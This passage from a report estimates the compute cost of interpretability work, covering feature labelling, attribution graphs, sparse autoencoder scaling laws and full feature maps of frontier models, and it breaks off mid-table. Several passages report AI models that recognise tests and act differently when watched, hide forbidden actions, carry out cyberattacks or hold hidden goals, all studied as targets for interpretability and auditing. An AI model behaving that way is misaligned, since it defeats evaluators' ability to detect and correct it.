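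The language models showed no sign of using the middle-token shortcut in the few cases that could reveal it. Still, a high score on such a test isn't good evidence that the explanation is right. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can get without the explanation, and also tests scorers with shuffled explanations. Testing shuffled explanations for every feature would double the cost of scoring, but a sample would probably be enough.

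### What has happened to prices

The largest drop in cost came from changing the method, mostly by replacing simulation with detection and fuzzing. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

The price of a basic explanation has barely changed since then. EleutherAI put it at $160 per million features with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren et al., 2025) reports about $0.0002 per feature with the same model, or $200 per million, and $3,000 per million with the larger GPT-4o. Figures in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) imply about $180 per million.

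Scoring has become cheaper. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. With Jev, detection using 100 passages per feature costs $580 per million features, a tenth of Paulo and colleagues' estimate for Llama. Simulation costs $9,310, about a quarter of their estimate. Chen projects that detection with only 640 tokens per feature would cost $32 and take 17 hours for a 16K-wide dictionary on every layer of Gemma 2 2B.

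Researchers can also spend much more on each feature. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built an agent that proposes an explanation, writes test prompts, runs them through the subject model and revises the explanation. For each feature, it makes 13 model calls and uses about 17,000 tokens, which costs $0.006, or up to $0.13 with frontier models. A refined explanation beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model. But each original was compared with up to four refined explanations, so a refined one would win up to 80% of the time even if all of them were equally good.

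Some tests cost even more. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies intruder tests to a dictionary for a model of protein structure. In these tests, a language model has to spot the example that doesn't belong. Judging all 2,048 features would cost about $420, or $0.21 each. Testing only the features that reappear in independently trained dictionaries would cut this to $43, but would require training those extra dictionaries.

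At these prices, the total for 30 million features ranges from about $6,000 for one quick explanation each to about $6 million for intruder tests. The choice of method therefore affects the total far more than any recent change in per-token prices.

Labelling can also delay part of a release. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries from McDougall and colleagues were available before all their labels were ready, and Neuronpedia expected to finish the labels by 26 January 2026.

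### Hours per graph

Even with good labels, a person still has to make sense of hundreds of nodes. People usually group features with related meanings into supernodes, such as "Texas" or "say Austin", and then follow the connections between groups. Lindsey and colleagues, who did this by hand, say that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture is "usually clear within 1–2 hours", with more time needed for validation. The estimate given on a Neuronpedia podcast was also about two hours for an experienced circuit tracer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words.

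Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes two hours, one successful explanation takes about eight hours of work, or two and a half if researchers can recognise a hopeless graph in ten minutes.

At this stage, labour costs far more than computing. Computing the earlier 50-token graph for a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 200 seconds on one H100. If an H100-hour costs $3 and a researcher's hour costs $100, computing the graph costs 17 cents and the two hours spent reading it cost $200. Reading the 1,000 graphs a day from the earlier traffic sample would occupy 250 people working eight-hour days.

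### Letting a model group the nodes

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to group the features. Their pipeline describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then shows the model the 50 most influential features and asks it to form and name groups. The remaining features follow in batches of 50, and a final pass merges duplicate groups and moves misplaced features. Processing a graph with 40 to 80 features costs about $0.05, and one with about 585 features costs about $0.60.

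The pipeline's results were compared with 15 graphs that people had annotated, all for Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model had to choose which of ten features belonged to a group, given the group's description. It chose correctly 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% to 93% of the time for the automated ones. A second test, on example texts, gave the human and automated groups nearly equal scores. The pipeline also found the intermediate step, such as Texas in the Dallas question, in 97 of 100 similar prompts. Suppressing the group it had found lowered the probability of the correct answer. This is better evidence that the group contributes to the model's answer than the description scores are.

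Arora and colleagues group neurons by their effects instead of their descriptions. For each neuron, their software measures how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each candidate output. The software then clusters neurons with similar profiles, and language models write and score several descriptions of each cluster. On the capitals task, the automated descriptions predicted input effects about as well as human ones (average correlations of 0.77 versus 0.78) and predicted output effects better (0.81 versus 0.65). The pipeline keeps the highest-scoring description, which probably helps it in this comparison. A person still has to choose the number of clusters.

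Grouping can take more compute than computing the graph. It used about 942,000 GPT-5 mini tokens for each of Patel and colleagues' larger graphs. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if it has 70 billion active parameters, grouping one of these graphs would take 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Computing a short graph for Gemma 2 2B takes about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or about 1/200 as much. For the 50-token graph and the 100-billion-parameter model, grouping and computing the graph would take about the same amount of compute.

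Because the pipeline describes features as they appear, it doesn't need a fully labelled dictionary. At 585 features per graph, a lab could annotate about 51,000 graphs before writing 30 million descriptions, and more if it reused descriptions. Cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so annotating 1,000 graphs a day, each with 1,000 nodes, would cost about $1,000 a day.

Researchers also have to find the graphs worth reading. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for snippets of Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was. They reviewed the top ten by hand and found two worth presenting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt never mentioned water.

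The method has so far worked best on simple prompts. It doesn't use the connections between features or the features' positions in the text, although people use both when they read a graph. On arithmetic problems, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that researchers had found by hand.

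## What does more compute buy?

A dictionary with more features, trained on more text, captures more of what is in a model's activations. The improvement is predictable enough for laboratories to plan training runs around it. But the gains shrink as dictionaries grow, and reconstructing the activations more accurately doesn't always explain them better.

### Measuring the return

The most common measure is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between an activation vector x and the dictionary's version of it, x̂. Gao and colleagues divide this by the error from always guessing the average vector:

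normalised error = Σ ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ Σ ‖x − mean‖²

variance explained = 1 − normalised error

A dictionary that does no better than guessing the average explains none of the variance, and a perfect one explains all of it.

Neither number shows whether the missing part affects the model's predictions. To test this, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction partway through a forward pass, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Gao and colleagues found that this downstream loss follows a power law in the reconstruction error when the number of active features stays fixed. The error is therefore a reasonable guide to downstream loss, and takes less compute to measure.

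A dictionary of unlimited width could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but it would explain nothing. In addition to measuring reconstruction error, Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether single features could predict the answers to 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, whether simple token patterns explained when a feature fired, and whether removing a feature changed only a few of the model's outputs. Wider dictionaries generally did better on these tests. Allowing more active features per token made the token patterns fit worse but improved results on the other two tests, up to a point.

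### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. They varied the number of features and training steps, and tracked a loss that adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error. When compute was split optimally between features and steps, the loss fell approximately as a power law of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about the same percentage.

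The best number of features grew somewhat faster with compute than the best number of training steps. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so with 100 times the compute, the best choice would be a little more than 10 times as many features and a little less than 10 times as many steps. Templeton and colleagues warn that this may change with larger amounts of compute. They also found that the larger a dictionary is, the rarer a concept can be and still have a feature in it.

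Gao and colleagues found a similar power law for GPT-4, but they question whether the lowest error for a given amount of compute is the right target. That target is reasonable for a language model, which people use for its predictions, but researchers train an SAE to get its features. A wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily because it has more features to choose from, even if each one is poorly trained. Gao and colleagues also set the budget another way, by fixing the width and training until the error stops falling.

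Training to convergence takes more text as the dictionary grows. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed rose as the width to the power 0.65, so total compute rises as the width to the power 1.65. Doubling the number of features takes about 3.1 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues say the ideal budget lies somewhere between the two rules, and that the trend in tokens must eventually break because otherwise each feature in a very wide dictionary would receive almost no training signal.

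Their curves fit much better with an irreducible error, a constant that remains however wide the dictionary gets. For converged GPT-4 dictionaries with 32 active features per token, their fitted formula reduces to

normalised error ≈ 1.49 × M^(−0.163) + 0.20

where M is the dictionary width. This gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 features, 0.36 for 1 million and 0.30 for 16 million. Going from the smallest of these dictionaries to the largest takes 128^1.65, or about 3,000 times as much compute, and removes a little over half of the error that more features can remove. The other 0.20 stays. Allowing 128 active features instead of 32 lowers it only to 0.18.

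Gao and colleagues hadn't expected the constant and aren't sure what causes it. Some of a model's activity may be unstructured noise, which an SAE of any size can barely compress. Some may have structure that a sum of a few fixed directions can't capture. A different kind of dictionary might capture that structure, but a larger SAE would not.

### A ceiling on Llama 3.1 8B

More recently, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) found a similar limit on a much smaller model in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They ran their main experiments on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs that averaged 32 active features per token. The table shows the best variance explained for each width and training length, and a calculation of the FLOP for the longest runs.

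| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens | FLOP at 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| 32K | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 64K | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 128K | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 8.2 × 10¹⁸ |

At the longest training length, each time a dictionary's width doubles, the variance it explains rises by roughly 2 to 3 points, where a point is 0.01. Doubling the training text from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens adds less than a point at every width, and almost nothing for the narrowest dictionaries. A 128K-wide SAE trained on 640 million tokens takes the same compute as a 64K-wide one trained on twice as many, but explains 0.8 points more. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that width should grow faster than training length.

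Koriagin and colleagues fitted their results with

variance explained = 0.760 − A × M^(−α) − B × N^(−β)

where N is the number of training tokens, with a discount for reused ones, and the other letters are fitted constants. With unlimited features and text, the formula reaches 0.760, only 4 points above the best SAE in the table. The remaining error of 0.24 is close to the 0.20 calculated for GPT-4 at the same sparsity, although the two projects used different layers and scaled the activations differently.

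The exact height of the ceiling is uncertain. The three doublings of width in the last column of results gained 2.8, 2.2 and 1.7 points, each gain about three-quarters of the one before. If that pattern continued, further doublings would add another 5 points in total and pass the ceiling. The fit also covers only an eightfold range of widths, and its largest run took less than 5 H100-hours at half peak speed.

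The ceiling also depends on sparsity. On the same layer, Koriagin and colleagues trained a 32K-wide SAE that settled at about 100 active features per token. It explained 0.763 of the variance, more than the formula allows at any width with 32 active features per token. But a person then has to make sense of about three times as many features on each token.

### Dead features

Part of the compute spent on a wide dictionary can go to features that never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. Their dictionaries had the following numbers of live features:

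| Features trained | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only 11 times as many live features. Since dead features use compute too, the largest dictionary used 2.9 times as much compute per live feature as it would have if none were dead.

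Gao and colleagues largely solved this problem. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their test runs died. To prevent this, the team set each feature's encoder weights equal to its decoder weights at the start of training, and added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 were dead. That left about 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice as wide.

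A small share of dead features doesn't guarantee that the live ones are useful. A feature for a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would probably count as dead, even if it worked perfectly.

### A tenth of GPT-4's compute

Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4 and measured the downstream loss. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance on a common scale where 0% is the loss after replacing the same activations with zeros. Even a poor dictionary scores well on this scale, because setting the residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions.

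"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" proposed a more demanding measure: how much training compute an ordinary language model would need to match the loss of the model with the SAE inserted. GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

A language model's loss falls slowly as its training compute grows, so a fairly small rise in loss is equivalent to a large cut in compute. The SAE may therefore have captured more than a tenth of what GPT-4 knows. But losing what the SAE missed hurt GPT-4's predictions as much as losing the last 90% of its training compute would have. For a frontier model, the missing part could include the newest abilities, which safety researchers have particular reason to study.

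The test replaced activations at only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. Replacing them at every layer would probably do more damage, because each layer would receive an input that was already slightly wrong.

### How faithful are cross-layer transcoders?

A CLT allows that harder test because it can replace all of a model's MLPs at once. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in their 18-layer research model with their largest CLT, which had 10 million features. With the CLT in place, the model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They left out prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the match is probably better on ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict.

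Smaller CLTs matched the original model less often, and per-layer transcoders did worse than CLTs. The largest CLT for the research model had a normalised error of 11.5%. A CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, even though it had three times as many features and more of them were active on each token.

An attribution graph reproduces the model's output exactly because its error nodes supply whatever the features miss, so part of the explanation may be unexplained error. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a 10-million-feature CLT and 0.37 with the same number of per-layer features. Across their prompts, adding features brought large but diminishing improvements.

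Even a graph with few errors can describe the wrong mechanism. To test for this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the frozen stand-in that the graph describes. One layer later, the effects in the two models were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) and a normalised error of about 0.4. The differences grew significantly over the following layers.

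Larger dictionaries didn't fix this. The direction of the effects was about as accurate for small CLTs as for large ones, and may have become slightly less accurate as the dictionaries grew. The size of the effects was less accurate in larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the stand-in gets the size wrong because, unlike the original model, it can't rescale its vectors after a change. If so, the problem comes from how the graph is built, and training a larger CLT won't solve it. Researchers can still test a short chain of features directly in the original model, and those tests mostly agreed with the graphs. There is more reason to doubt long chains, regardless of how much compute went into the dictionary.

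About a quarter of traced prompts gave satisfying insight, but that result comes from one 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it doesn't show whether a larger CLT would succeed more often. More features wouldn't help with prompts where the important step is choosing which token to attend to, because the graphs leave out how that choice is made.

### Is the spending worthwhile?

The team behind Gemma Scope spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then gave that research a lower priority. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why. The team came to think it had been a mistake to judge its dictionaries mainly by how much error remained at a given sparsity, because the error showed no sign of going away and nobody could say what researchers could do with a lower but still substantial error. Larger dictionaries did pick up concepts that smaller ones had left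 in the error, so at least some of what remains is meaningful.

The team learned more from practical tests, many of which had disappointing results. It had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). The team mentions one exception, in which SAEs seemed better at detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English.

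Google DeepMind gives particular weight to Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in the standard tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activations that represented this awareness, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Directions from SAEs, which researchers had hoped would be cleaner, did no better.

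The difference in compute is enormous. The following calculation assumes a model with 100 billion active parameters and vectors of 8,192 numbers, two prompts of 100 tokens each, and a 131K-wide SAE trained on 8 billion tokens:

- Direction from two prompts: 2 × 10¹¹ × 200 = 4 × 10¹³ FLOP
- Collecting activations for the SAE: 2 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10⁹ = 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP
- Training the SAE: 12 × 131,072 × 8,192 × 8 × 10⁹ = 1.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP
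- SAE total per feature: 1.7 × 10²¹ ÷ 131,072 = 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Each SAE feature takes over 300 times as much compute as the direction obtained from two prompts. The ratio falls to about 20 if enough dictionaries share the activations to make the compute for collecting them negligible per dictionary. An SAE is therefore a wasteful way to find a direction for a concept that a researcher can already name.

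Using a model's own neurons requires no dictionary training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models based on what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These neurons steered the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but better than searching for keywords or similar passages. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

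The case for dictionaries is stronger when researchers don't know what to look for, because a pair of contrasting prompts can't reveal something nobody thought to put in them. Google DeepMind credits SAEs with revealing that models have features for whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with helping auditors uncover a model's hidden goal. Researchers used CLTs to discover that a model was planning ahead. The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for such discoveries, but not useful enough to justify the field's level of investment.

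That judgement is mainly about developing new dictionary methods. Trained dictionaries can be quick to use, and Google DeepMind recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has CLTs and can generate graphs easily. This helps explain why the team released Gemma Scope 2 later the same month, which took an estimated 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP or more to train. In the announcement, Google DeepMind says it has deprioritised fundamental SAE research but hopes the suite will be useful to others. It also suggests that users tracing circuits may prefer the 16K-wide transcoders to the 262K-wide ones, because graphs made with the wider ones can take a lot of compute on large models.

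Critics of the shift think practical tests are the wrong way to judge this research. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be used for, and that demanding a use in advance steers researchers away from important discoveries. Similarly, *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if interpretability research has to beat simpler methods on every task, the work that survives will be whatever scores well, even if it explains little. Google DeepMind accepts that undirected research may produce more of the largest breakthroughs and says its own team disagrees about how much of it to do. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it.

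The scaling results weaken the case for training larger SAEs, though they don't settle that disagreement. Dictionaries of existing sizes have already produced discoveries, and the measured gains from additional width are small and shrinking. A larger dictionary might still be worthwhile if the rare concepts it adds are important, such as those related to deception. Reconstruction error can't measure that benefit, because it gives little weight to concepts that seldom appear in the text.

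Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to explain everything inside a model. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team historically aimed to break models into understandable parts and describe how they interact, but over the past year shifted substantially towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Another is that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and have tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this behaviour.

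Work on dictionaries continues on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early work on a variant called turn-averaged SAEs and calls SAEs a valuable tool.

Other methods may take more compute than dictionaries. For *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Their method helped reveal that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed, but didn't say, that it was being tested. It also beat other methods on a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. But the descriptions can include thoughts the model never had, and they don't show which part of the vector led to which words.

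Training the first copy would take roughly 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per vector, assuming a 100-billion-parameter model, 100-token descriptions and 8 FLOP per parameter for each generated token. That is about 6,000 times as much compute as training the example SAE on the same vector. The total could still be lower if the method needs far fewer vectors. The finished descriptions also need no separate labelling.

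## What fraction of a frontier model's training compute would a full map take?

The answer depends mostly on how much detail a full map needs. Three levels of coverage are useful for comparison:

- A one-layer map is a single large dictionary at one site in one layer. OpenAI and Anthropic have each trained one on a commercial model.
- A survey map covers every layer in as much detail as Gemma Scope did, with three sites per layer, five sparsity levels, 8 billion training tokens and about 37 features for every number in the model's vectors.
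- A near-complete map has a feature for nearly every concept the model represents, at every layer. No laboratory has reported making one for a large language model.

For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP or more to train, a one-layer map takes less than 0.1% of training compute and a survey map about 0.5% or less. A near-complete map would probably take more compute than training the model did, perhaps a hundred times more. These figures assume dense arithmetic.

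### One layer of GPT-4

The largest dictionary with a published token count for a single layer is the 16-million-feature one that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4's residual stream for 40 billion tokens. The calculation uses a round 10,000 for GPT-4's unpublished vector length:

- FLOP per token: 12 × 16 × 10⁶ × 10,000 = 1.9 × 10¹²
- Total: 1.9 × 10¹² × 40 × 10⁹ = 7.7 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 43,000 H100-hours at half of peak speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the hardware OpenAI used and how long training lasted. It rates the estimate as low-precision. The dictionary therefore took about 0.4% as much compute as training GPT-4. The share still rounds to 0.4% with GPT-3's longer vectors, the length used in the earlier labelling estimate.

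Collecting the activations took additional compute. If GPT-4 was trained on 10 trillion tokens, a full forward pass over the dictionary's 40 billion tokens of text would take 40 billion ÷ (3 × 10 trillion) = 0.13% of its training compute, and covering more layers would add little.

Gao and colleagues cut their text into passages of only 64 tokens, so a feature that depends on something the model read thousands of tokens earlier could not have appeared. Even for this one layer, the dictionary mainly covers what GPT-4 represents when it reads short passages.

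### One layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic has disclosed less about its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues reported that the largest has 33.6 million features, but they deliberately withheld the model's size and gave no token count. They worked on the residual stream partly because its vectors have fewer dimensions than those inside the MLP, so a dictionary takes less compute to train.

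With vectors of 8,192 numbers and the same 40 billion tokens as OpenAI used, the largest dictionary would have taken

12 × 33.6 × 10⁶ × 8,192 × 40 × 10⁹ = 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Both assumptions are guesses. Between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, the total ranges from 3.3 × 10²² to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Sonnet's training compute is also unknown. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has an estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Claude 3 Opus, the larger model in the same family, but none for Sonnet. The dictionary took between 0.2% and 2% of the Opus estimate. Sonnet presumably took less compute than Opus, so the dictionary's share of Sonnet's compute is probably higher for any given token count.

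### From one layer to all of them

Training dictionaries like OpenAI's throughout GPT-4 would soon take as much compute as training the model itself. The table assumes 100 layers, close to GPT-3's 96, and the same vector length at every site.

| Dictionaries of 16 million features | Number | FLOP | Share of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one site | 1 | 7.7 × 10²² | 0.4% |
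| Every layer, one site | 100 | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 37% |
| Every layer, three sites | 300 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 110% |
| Every layer, three sites, five sparsity levels | 1,500 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 times |

A survey map takes far less, because each dictionary is narrower and trains on less text. Keeping Gemma Scope's ratio of 36.6 features for every number in the vector gives 366,000 features per dictionary:

12 × 100 × 3 × 5 × 366,000 × 10,000 × 8 × 10⁹ = 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP

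That is 2.5% of GPT-4's training compute. The share was higher for Gemma 2 9B, about 7%, because its dictionaries were trained on more text relative to the amount used to train the model.

The survey map takes about 220 times less compute and loses little reconstruction accuracy. Gao and colleagues' fitted formula for GPT-4 gives a normalised error of 0.38 for a converged dictionary with 366,000 features and 32 active per token, compared with 0.30 for one with 16 million features. The survey map mainly loses rare concepts, so whether a laboratory can settle for it depends on how much those concepts matter to its work.

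### Anthropic's "more than training" judgement

The best-known statement about the compute needed for a near-complete map is in the limitations section of Templeton and colleagues' 2024 paper. They thought it "quite likely" that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features, even in the one layer they studied. They wrote that getting all the features in all layers would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models", which they called untenable, and that the field needed much more efficient algorithms.

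This was a judgement, not a calculation. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has and no way to tell when they had found them all. They also weren't sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

They did have evidence that their dictionaries were incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. To study the gap more systematically, the team checked for features for 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), and found them for nearly all the common concepts but not for most of the rare ones.

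The cutoff frequency, above which a dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept, was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of live features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million words or tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the results by the number of live features, the curves for all three dictionaries nearly coincided. They concluded that a dictionary would need about a billion live features to have one dedicated to something mentioned once in a billion tokens.

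A larger dictionary also needs more training text. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times for the dictionary to learn it, the number of tokens needed is proportional to the number of features, and ten times as many features would take 100 times as much compute.

OpenAI's dictionary provides a starting point for this calculation, with 40 billion ÷ 16 million = 2,500 tokens per feature. For M features per layer, all of them live, and one dictionary in each of 100 layers:

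near-complete map ≈ 12 × 100 × 10,000 × M × 2,500 × M = 3 × 10¹⁰ × M² FLOP

If each layer had ten times as many features as the 12 million live ones found in Sonnet, a full map would take 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 20 times Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. At 100 times as many features, it would take 4.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 2,000 times that estimate. For models of that period, this supports Anthropic's judgement that a full map would take much more compute than training the model, even if a layer has only ten times as many features as were found.

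### How far the evidence goes

The pattern comes from three dictionaries for one layer of one model, with between 1 million and 12 million live features. Extending it to a billion features means extrapolating to about 80 times the size of the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues also chose concepts that were easy to count, each with a one-word name that had few other meanings. They measured each concept's frequency by searching for its name, which produced some false matches for names like "lead".

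This way of counting mentions doesn't work for abstract ideas such as hiding one's intentions, so it's unclear whether the pattern holds for the features that matter most to safety. At least some of those features don't need an enormous dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' examples for secrecy, honesty and inner conflict all come from the dictionary with a million features, while their examples for biological weapons, software backdoors and biding one's time come from the largest.

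A dictionary can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. For example, it could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". A useful map may therefore need far fewer features than there are concepts, although it would be harder to read.

Some of the extra features in a wider dictionary also split concepts that a smaller one already covered. The smallest Sonnet dictionary had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Other features were new, including a group about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. If much of the extra width goes to ever finer distinctions, researchers could add features indefinitely without reaching a complete set.

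Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a concept needs to be common in the model's training text or in the dictionary's for a dictionary to learn a feature for it, because they trained the dictionaries on a mixture much like Sonnet's own training data. If it's the dictionary's text, researchers looking for features related to nerve agents, for example, could train on more chemistry documents. This would help them find features for chosen subjects sooner, but wouldn't help with concepts nobody thought to include.

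There is strong evidence that existing dictionaries are incomplete, but much weaker evidence about how many features a complete one would need. That number largely determines how much compute a full map would take.

### What frontier models took to train in 2026

Laboratories rarely publish training compute, but Anthropic has given an upper limit for many of its models. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

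"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Nesov gives an example in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had previously estimated higher figures for Claude models and lowered them after McCandlish's statement. Outside estimates can easily be off by this much. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the compute of models whose compute was already known, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

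Other developers have used more. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok-3, released in 2025, and rates the estimate as high-precision. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), but it doesn't grow with every release. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke with the large increases of earlier GPT models. Continuing the pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. A map can therefore take a larger share of a new model's training compute than of its predecessor's, even if the map takes the same amount of compute.

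### Low, middle and high cases

The table uses 10²⁷, 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁶ FLOP for the model's training compute. All three cases assume 100 layers and vectors of 10,000 numbers. The near-complete map has one dictionary per layer at a single sparsity level, with 2,500 training tokens per feature.

| | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the model (FLOP) | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
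| One-layer map, as for GPT-4 | 0.008% | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| Survey map | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Near-complete map: features per layer | 100 million | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Near-complete map: tokens per dictionary | 250 billion | 2.5 trillion | 25 trillion |
| Near-complete map: FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Near-complete map: share of training compute | 30% | 100 times | 30,000 times |

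A one-layer map or a survey map would take a small enough share of training compute that a frontier laboratory could produce either as routine work. The shares would be higher for the many Claude models trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a survey map would take 2.6% of the training compute.

The low case for a near-complete map assumes that Templeton and colleagues had found about an eighth of the features in their layer, which is more optimistic than their own judgement. The high case isn't obviously an overestimate of what a model knows, though it may look absurd. A concept mentioned once in 10 billion tokens would appear 4,000 times in 40 trillion tokens of training text, which could be enough for a large model to learn it.

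The middle case would be impractical for other reasons too. Each dictionary would have 2 × 10⁹ × 10,000 = 20 trillion parameters. At 10 bytes per parameter, training one would fill the memory of 2,500 H100s. Storing the activations for all 100 layers at 16-bit precision would take 5 exabytes, about 45 times what Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2. At the 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per label calculated earlier, labelling all 100 billion features would take 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost a quarter of the model's training compute.

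Even so, the reconstructions would improve only modestly. Extending Gao and colleagues' formula to a billion features gives a normalised error of 0.25, compared with 0.30 at 16 million.

### The assumption that matters most

The number of features per layer affects the result far more than any other assumption. The next table shows how much the near-complete map's share of training compute changes when each assumption varies across a plausible range and the others stay fixed.

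| Assumption | Range | Effect on the share |
|---|---|---|
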